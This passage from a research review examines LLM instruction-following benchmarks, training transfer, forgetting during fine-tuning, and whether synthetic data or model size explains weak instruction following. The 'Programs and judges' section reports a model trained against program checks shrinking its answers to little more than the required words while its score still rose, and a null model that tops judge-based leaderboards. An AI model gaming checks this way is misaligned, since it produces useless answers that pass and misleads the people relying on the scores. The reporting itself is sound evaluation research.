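*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* split IFEval, using 433 prompts to build DPO data and keeping 108 for testing. After one round of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on the held-out IFEval prompts but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench, a gain that could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B gained more on IFBench, where it rose from 22.5% to 36.4%, than on the held-out IFEval prompts, where it rose from 80.6% to 88.0%. Llama had less room to improve on IFEval, but that doesn't explain why it gained more than Qwen on IFBench. How much of the improvement carries over to new instructions evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

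### What helps the skill carry over

Pyatkin and colleagues varied their training data to see what made models generalise. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither IFEval nor IFBench has more than three per prompt. They also trained models on their 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest when training included all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less.

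Models can struggle with a familiar constraint when its numbers are unfamiliar. In one run, the training prompts set a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test prompts set a maximum of between 1 and 20. Models trained on a different range from the test in this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. The models had therefore learned to meet limits similar to those in training, but had only partly learned to count to whatever limit the prompt set.

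The runs that left out a whole category of constraint are weaker evidence about transfer. Training on other categories did not make up for leaving out length limits or keywords. Leaving out format constraints lowered scores only a little, but that may just be because Tulu 3 was already good at following them.

The comparison of training methods shows more clearly that a large lead on IFEval may not carry over to new constraints. Starting from the same Tulu 3 checkpoint, GRPO led DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 points on the new constraints in IFBench (30.6% versus 29.3%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The GRPO run also scored far below the team's best Tulu 3 run, which reached 44.6% on IFBench. Part of that difference may be because the GRPO run used only about 32,000 prompts, fewer than most of the team's experiments.

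Models trained directly from a base model did best on IFBench. Their prompt told them to reason before answering, and they were allowed much longer answers than the other models. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning, which would count against the view that reasoning competes with following instructions. But these models also had a different starting point, and the Qwen model was a poor assistant in other respects.

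The multi-turn results suggest that part of the difficulty is meeting a constraint while composing an answer. After RLVR on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on single-turn IFBench and 71.7% on the multi-turn version, where it only had to rewrite an existing answer. Training on a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn prompts raised the single-turn score to 54.8%.

### Ten versions of the same prompt

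A model might also fail on IFEval's own constraints when the prompt changes slightly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tested this with word limits. They gave Qwen3-8B 10,944 prompts that differed in the number of words requested, and found that changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

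They then wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a further requirement that the scoring ignores, and three change the limit or the task. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words becomes a request for one of around 450. A model earns credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions:

$$\text{reliable@10} = \frac{1}{541}\sum_{i=1}^{541}\prod_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij},$$

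where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer to version $j$ of prompt $i$ meets every original or adjusted constraint, and 0 otherwise.

This standard is strict because a model that passed 90% of all versions, with its failures scattered at random, would pass all ten versions of only 35% of prompts. To see how much of the drop comes from random variation between runs, Dong and colleagues also gave four models the original prompt ten times and counted the prompts they passed every time.

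| Model | IFEval | Same prompt, all ten attempts | All ten versions | Relative drop from IFEval to ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | – | 22.2 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | – | 78.4 | 18% |

Relative drops among the 26 open models ran from 23% for Llama 3.3 70B to 62% for Qwen3-0.6B, and GPT-5 had the smallest drop of all 46 models. Small models generally had larger drops, but training mattered too, since Qwen3-4B was much more reliable than the older and larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

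For the three small models with repeated attempts, about half of the fall also appeared when the prompt did not change. The comparison is rough, because the repeated attempts used random sampling while the ten prompt versions used the model's most probable tokens. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is likely to give inconsistent results both when a prompt is repeated and when it is changed slightly.

Rephrasing prompts lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score less than the other changes did. The model passed the original and all three rephrasings for 41.4% of prompts, compared with 33.3% for the versions with an added requirement and 34.2% for those with a changed limit or task. This suggests that models have more trouble carrying out a slightly different request than understanding new wording. But the results don't show that models memorised IFEval's prompts, because even a model that did equally well on originals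 and variants would score lower when it had to pass every version of a prompt.

Fine-tuning could improve reliability, but only with data very similar to the test prompts. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its score on the ten versions fell slightly. Training on other variants of IFEval's prompts raised the score from 34.8% to above 45%. They had removed only exact copies of the test prompts from the training data, so this gain is weak evidence that the model would follow unfamiliar instructions more reliably.

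### Other languages and tasks

Translating a prompt changes it more drastically while keeping the constraint. *IndicIFEval* (2026) compared English prompts with versions in 14 Indian languages. Qwen3-4B scored higher than Gemma-3-4B in English (85.0% to 81.9%) but lower on average in the Indian languages (54.3% to 60.1%). General weakness in those languages probably explains much of the drop from English, but an English IFEval score is still a poor guide to how well a model will follow instructions in Odia or Punjabi.

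*IFMTBench* (2026) found that IFEval was a good predictor of how 15 models ranked on translation tasks with added instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Among the best eight models, the correlation was only 0.65 for IFEval and 0.55 for IFBench. The paper concludes that general tests do not reliably rank the best models. However, both correlations are very uncertain with only eight models, and a narrower range of ability tends to weaken any correlation.

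### Instructions that contradict training habits

Some requests are difficult because they ask for the opposite of what fine-tuning trains models to do. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions of eight such types, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others require code without comments, a set number of spelling mistakes, or wrong answers to easy questions. This difficulty resembles the pattern overfitting that Chen and colleagues proposed, except that the habits come from SFT rather than pretraining.

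Rankings changed considerably from those on IFEval. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large model that answers without a reasoning trace, fell from 5th of 15 to 15th. On the English questions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 49.2% and the ordinary version 30.4%. The reasoning version did worse, with 11.1% against 27.0%, on questions containing an error that the model should point out. For example, one question says that a factory makes 36 televisions a day in one workshop and 40 in another, and asks for the total over 20 days, but none of the four options is the right answer, 1,520. Noticing such an error is not quite the same as following an explicit instruction, and the reasoning version did better on most of the question types closer to instruction following.

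The smallest open model in the study has 30 billion parameters. Larger Qwen3 models tended to score higher, which suggests that models with 14 billion parameters or fewer would do poorly on these instructions, but the study did not test any.

### Constraints on part of an answer

People often want a requirement to apply to only one part of a document, for example that the second section include a table. IFEval and IFBench check each constraint against the whole answer. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which most constraints apply to a single section. One task asks for an article about the Ice Hockey World Championships that follows a given outline. The history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official championship. Programs check the language and how often "tournament" appears, and a judge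 model checks whether the section covers the required content.

The test has 784 tasks, some of which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole answer. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on tasks with an outline and 71% on those without. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, averaged 59% with an outline and 71% without. When Goldstein and colleagues added constraints to other sections, GPT-5 nano's score on a section whose own constraints had not changed fell by about 5.5% per step in difficulty, while GPT-5.5's fell by about 1.5%. How well a weaker model follows one instruction in isolation is therefore a poor guide to how well it will follow a long list of them.

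The training experiment in *LIFT* is the most direct evidence here on whether instruction-following skill carries over from one test to another. Goldstein and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain, which Pyatkin and colleagues had released, or LIFT-Train, their own set of document tasks. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two other instruction-following tests, use constraints that people wrote.

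| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train raised the score on its own test, LIFT, by 40 points and IFBench by less than 1, while IFTrain raised IFBench by 16 points and LIFT by less than 3. Scores on the two outside tests changed by less than 2 points in all four cases, which may well be chance, though Goldstein and colleagues say that LIFT-Train improved them and IFTrain made them worse. Neither kind of training seems to have made the model noticeably better on tests that did not resemble the training.

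### Programs and judges

Program-checked tests are inexpensive and consistent, but a useless answer can get full marks. During the IFTrain run, the median length of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with longer training. Some answers contained little more than the required words. The model's IFBench score still rose because IFBench, like IFEval, does not check whether an answer addresses the request itself. LIFT-Train produced no such collapse, probably because most of its reward depended on the content.

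Judge models can assess content, tone and style, but they may reward the wrong things. Kelly and colleagues list known biases towards a judge's own writing, answers in a particular position, and longer answers. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt achieved top scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Judges' ratings can also conflict with programs' checks of the same answers. Pyatkin and colleagues compared four existing models on IFBench using GPT-4.1 ratings that ignored the constraints. Of the four, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's compliance had the most negative correlation with these ratings, which they took as a sign that the model favoured the constraint over the request.

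Asking a judge about one constraint at a time doesn't fully solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge, Gemma-4-31B, with people on 305 cases. The answer broke the constraint in 78 of these, but the judge wrongly passed 68 of them when it saw the full prompt and answer, and 45 when it saw only the relevant section. Such a judge will probably give scores that are too high, especially to models that write plausible text without quite doing as asked. *Inverse IFEval* chose a separate judge and prompt for each type of instruction, and reports that accuracy rose from 88% to 98%. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests judges, partly on prompts from IFBench and Inverse IFEval.

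### Small models in 2026

The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores persists in recent small models. Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and other devices, compared its LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct with four earlier models of similar size. Qwen reports IFEval scores of 91.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 89.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. The IFBench score for Qwen3.5-9B is included below.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Difference |
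|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 86.2 | 47.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7 | 21.3 | 52.4 |
| Granite 4.0-1B | 79.6 | 21.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.3 | 20.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 15.9 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 64.5 | 27.0 |

The exact differences between these scores mean little, because Liquid AI averaged IFEval's strict and loose scores but followed another company's method for IFBench, and Qwen may have used different rules again. Comparing models on a single benchmark within Liquid AI's results is safer. In those results, IBM's Granite 4.0-1B beats Gemma 3 1B by 16 points on IFEval but only half a point on IFBench. That pattern would be expected if Granite's training had concentrated on the kinds of constraints in IFEval, but nothing in the published results confirms that it did.

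LFM2.5 and Qwen3.5-9B do much better on IFBench than Tulu 3 8B did before its extra training. They may follow instructions better in general. But IFBench and its training set have been public since July 2025, so their developers may also have trained on similar constraints. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* mentions large-scale reinforcement learning for the model family, which is compatible with either explanation. IFBench could lose its value as a test of new instructions the same way IFEval did.

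Both models have different strengths from phi-4. Qwen3.5-9B has strong academic results, with 81.7 on GPQA and 82.5 on MMLU-Pro, and also scores well on both instruction tests. LFM2.5 is closer to the opposite of phi-4. It follows instructions well for its size, but Liquid AI advises against using it for programming or for tasks that depend on knowledge.

### What the tests leave out

IFEval barely covers the strict tables and exact styles that phi-4 handled poorly. *LIFT* includes tables and lists, and found that weaker models fell furthest behind on these types, among others, but it relies on a judge to grade them.

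None of these tests shows whether a model keeps following an instruction over a long working session. IFBench's multi-turn form includes only one rewrite, and *Inverse IFEval* includes conversations where the instructions change partway through, but no long series of tasks. These tests also do little to check whether an answer is true. *LIFT* checks that a section covers a topic, not that its facts are right, so a model could score well with a fluent and compliant article full of errors.

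The mix of constraints is artificial too. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of IFBench's constraints seem contrived and that many real requirements have no simple check. A request to keep a letter polite but firm, or to leave out anything a customer already knows, is more typical of office work than a fixed ratio of questions to statements. A model's IFBench score may therefore not show whether it is adequate for that work.

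## Whether synthetic data or small size is the cause

Phi-4 is a small model trained mostly on synthetic text, so either its size or its data might explain its weak instruction following. Size alone can't explain why it follows instructions worse than Qwen 2.5 14B, which is just as small, or Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller. A small model might still be easier to damage. Another possibility is that any narrow training weakens instruction following, whether or not the text is synthetic, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this explanation.

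### Forgetting

Training a model on new text changes parameters that its existing abilities also depend on. If the new text doesn't exercise an ability, nothing in the training preserves it, and it may weaken. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still followed instructions. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already finished post-training, on mixes of these documents and chat data. The chat data consisted of Tulu 3 prompts with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself.

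| Model | Questions about the company (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone lowered the model's IFEval score by 40 points. People presumably wrote most of those documents, so a large drop does not require synthetic text. Adding chat data prevented most of the drop, but no mix kept the original score.

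The company then used on-policy distillation, as Qwen had for its smaller models, but this time to restore a lost ability. Training minimises the average of

$$\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

over the student's own answers, where $\pi$ is the probability each model gives to the next token. The student therefore learns to avoid tokens that it favours much more than the teacher does. Here the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and the prompts came from Tulu 3, so this stage used no company documents.

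Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed training, but a gain that small could be due to chance. The chat data had made a much larger difference. Thinking Machines reports no result for distilling the model trained only on documents, which would have been a harder test.

The company also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers to the Tulu 3 prompts, and its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. A lack of instruction-following examples probably didn't cause the drop, because the prompts include them. The company suggests that each batch of answers differs slightly from what the model would write on average, so training on it shifts the model slightly, and the stored answers match the model less and less.

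### Narrow fine-tuning without the loss

How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SFT with FINCH, the paper's method for adjusting the learning rate during training. The researchers used both methods to teach two models facts about 200 fictional authors, with 20 synthetic questions and answers per author.

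| Model and method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on IFEval | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.4 | −19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 83.3 | −21.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, FINCH | 84.3 | 0.0 | −2.6 |

FINCH rests on a limit to how much one training step can worsen the model's predictions on older tasks:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + C_2\,\eta^2 L,$$

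where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The loss is high when the text surprises the model. FINCH sets $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so if the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. The formula gives only an upper limit, and actual forgetting could be far below it, but the schedule worked well in practice.

With FINCH, the same models learned the same synthetic text about as well and lost nothing on IFEval. Training on narrow or synthetic text therefore does not inevitably lower the IFEval score. Using a low learning rate throughout also protected Qwen3-4B's IFEval score, but the model's accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%.

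Under ordinary SFT, Llama mainly lost instruction following while Qwen mainly lost knowledge, so forgetting does not always produce a gap like phi-4's. It did produce one in *SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions from retrieved documents. IFEval fell from 71.9% to 45.1%, while MMLU fell only from 74.2 to 72.2. Reasoning also suffered, with MATH falling from 69.6 to 53.8.

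Instruction following can improve even when the synthetic training data covers a narrow subject. In the French study *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter assistant's IFEval score rose after fine-tuning on instructions generated from documents in one field. The format of those examples may have affected the score more than their subject did.

### Human and model authors compared

The available comparisons suggest that model-written answers are safer for fine-tuning than human-written ones, which is evidence against model-written text being harmful in itself. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training on model-written answers harmed performance on other tasks less than training on the reference answers supplied with a dataset. The reference answers contained more tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Leaving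 those tokens out of the training loss reduced the harm by a similar amount.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B predicted answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 better than human ones, and also learned better from them. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite another case where training on model-paraphrased reasoning worked better than training on manually written reasoning, even when the paraphrased reasoning contained errors.

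This fits the limit behind FINCH, since more predictable text produces a lower loss. It does not refute the results of the 2-billion-parameter experiment by Chen and colleagues, which added synthetic text during pretraining. Text that a fully trained assistant predicts easily could still be too uniform for pretraining a model.

Training on model-written answers can also severely reduce performance on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on the others. They compared SFT on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning, in which each model learns from answers it generates during training.

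| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |

All of these answers came from language models, so their being synthetic can't explain the difference. SFT on answers the model had written before training also caused heavy forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass largely avoided it. The team concludes that training text does the least harm when it comes from the model in its current state.

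Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered a base model's compliance with instructions even without synthetic traces. The drops in the table are averages over several tests, so they don't show how much of each one came from IFEval when the models trained on MMLU.

In the IFEval rows, SFT for instruction following damaged other abilities, so forgetting happens in both directions. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), from Motif Technologies, describes a similar problem with reinforcement learning. Training only on instruction following tended to weaken mathematics and programming, so the team trained the model on all three together.

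Zhang and Pavlick ran one of the few experiments that compared equal amounts of synthetic and original data. Their null result concerns the shortcut of treating one sentence as implying another if the two use the same words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly treat "the judge thanked the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer thanked the judge". They started with six versions of Llama 2 7B, already trained on anywhere from none to all of a standard training set, and trained each on up to 73,080 more examples, either original or written by another copy of Llama.

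The predicted pattern, better general accuracy but more reliance on the shortcut, appeared clearly at only one of the six starting points. Original examples still helped more, or hurt less, than synthetic ones in most settings. When the researchers selected only synthetic examples that fitted the shortcut, accuracy on the hardest cases fell towards zero. The test could therefore detect harmful data, and ordinary synthetic data was far less harmful. But classifying sentence pairs is very different from following a word limit as an assistant, so this result is weak evidence about phi-4's weakness.

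### Teacher-student mismatch

Training a model on a stronger model's answers can make it worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B answer 80,000 programming questions, about half of them repeats, and trained Qwen3-8B on the answers. Qwen3-8B's scores fell on both of the tests below.

| Training answers | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
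| None | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Written by the teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Written by the student, with the teacher's answer as a reference | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Written jointly | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The team attributes the harm to a mismatch in style. Qwen3-8B tends to open with phrases such as "Okay, let's see", while GPT-OSS-120B connects its steps differently. In the joint method, the student writes these connecting phrases and the final answer, and the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text where the other model should take over. The teacher still wrote up to 78% of the tokens, so most of the text can come from a stronger model without doing harm.

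Style is a plausible explanation, but the joint answers may also have been better. With both limited to 40,000 tokens, the joint method scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, partly because it tended to finish sooner. The third row of the table shows that student style was not enough by itself. The teacher's answers improved the Qwen3-8B base model but hurt the finished model, which suggests that they disturbed what the finished model had already learned.

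The choice of teacher model mattered even more in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, where synthetic data from Seed-OSS-36B raised a programming score from 51.8 to 63.7, while data from GPT-OSS-120B lowered it to 33.9. Knowing only that the data is synthetic is evidently not enough to predict whether a model will improve.

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had base models generate text from an empty context, with no task or prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on 5 million tokens from each model. Its own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe, was worse, and text from Llama 3.2 1B was the worst and often lowered scores. The same amount of ordinary text did not produce the gains in mathematics and programming.

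This study also complicates the explanation based on surprise. At one sampling setting, the student assigned almost equally low probabilities to its own text and Llama's, yet only training on its own text helped. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that compatibility between source and student matters, though they did not measure how the two kinds of text changed the student's parameters.

None of these mismatch studies reports instruction-following scores from both before and after training. Training on data in an unfamiliar style might make a model worse at following format requests, as it did with programming, but phi-4-reasoning improved on IFEval after training on another model's reasoning.

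### The effect of size

The evidence on size is limited. The most useful comparison is in *SelfAug*, which trained five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the same document-question task using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The task score runs from −100, if every answer is wrong, to 100.

| Parameters | Task score before | Task score after | IFEval before | IFEval after | Fall on IFEval |
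|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −46.8 | 6.4 | 61.4 | 49.5 | 11.8 |
| 7 billion | −13.1 | 8.8 | 71.9 | 48.8 | 23.1 |
| 14 billion | −26.3 | 14.3 | 79.7 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| 32 billion | −40.9 | 18.0 | 77.5 | 60.8 | 16.6 |
| 72 billion | −20.3 | 19.9 | 83.7 | 52.9 | 30.9 |

IFEval scores fell at every size, and the smallest model's fell the least. This is strong evidence against the idea that only small models forget, but it does not show that larger ones forget more, because the drops follow no steady trend with size, the smallest model started with a lower score, and the same training choices may not suit every size equally. The team also did not publish MMLU or MATH scores at each size, so the table can't show whether the gap between knowledge and instruction following widens as models shrink.

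Other comparisons suggest that training on synthetic data harms larger models less. Among the Qwen 2.5 models distilled for reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version trailed its ordinary counterpart on IFEval by less than the 14-billion-parameter version did. The teacher's answers that made Qwen3-8B worse at programming made Qwen3-30B-A3B slightly better, though that model also differs in design, since only about 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

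In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly after, adjusting for lucky guesses. After continued pretraining on code or mathematics, larger models forgot slightly less. The tests were multiple-choice, but the team also read individual answers and found that the models followed constraints and formats less closely. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then add a block of code.

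IFEval scores from before training clearly show that size affects how well models follow instructions. It is still unknown whether size also affects how much of that ability models lose from a given kind of training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would take models already trained as assistants, from one family and in two or more sizes, and fine-tune a separate copy of each on each of four sets of worked answers. People would write two of the sets and a model would write the other two, all covering the same problems with answers of the same length. One human-written set and one model-written set would include constraints in the prompts, such as a word limit or a required table, and their answers would be checked to meet those constraints. Every model would take an academic test and an instruction-following test before and after fine-tuning.

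Let $\Delta(a, c, n)$ be the change in the instruction-following score after training on text by author $a$, with or without constraints ($c$), at size $n$. The effect of authorship is

$$\Delta(\text{model}, c, n) - \Delta(\text{person}, c, n),$$

and the effect of including constraints is

$$\Delta(a, \text{with}, n) - \Delta(a, \text{without}, n).$$

If synthetic text causes the loss in instruction following, models trained on synthetic answers should do worse than models trained on human-written ones, even when the prompts include constraints. If narrow training or missing instructions cause it, both sets without constraints should produce a loss, and adding constraints should prevent it whoever wrote the answers. If small models lose the ability more easily, the losses should be larger in smaller models, again whoever wrote the answers.

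Other factors could confound the comparison. The model may assign lower probability to human answers than to model-written ones, so the researchers would need to report the training loss and try several learning rates. A second model-written set with varied formats would separate the effect of synthetic text from that of uniform text. Training extra copies of the model on ordinary text would show how much of any decline in performance comes from further training alone. Scoring the academic test both strictly and by meaning would keep format errors from being counted as lost knowledge.

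IFEval has enough prompts to detect a large effect but not a subtle one. For scores near 70%, an unpaired comparison of two final models would need a difference of about 5.5 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The authorship effect would have to differ by about 8 points between two model sizes to reach the same threshold. Repeated training runs and published results for each prompt would help, as would testing unfamiliar constraints with IFBench.

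Testing whether synthetic pretraining text makes a model harder to teach would require a control model pretrained on ordinary text, which the 2-billion-parameter experiment lacked. Fine-tuning finished assistants would still not settle the question.
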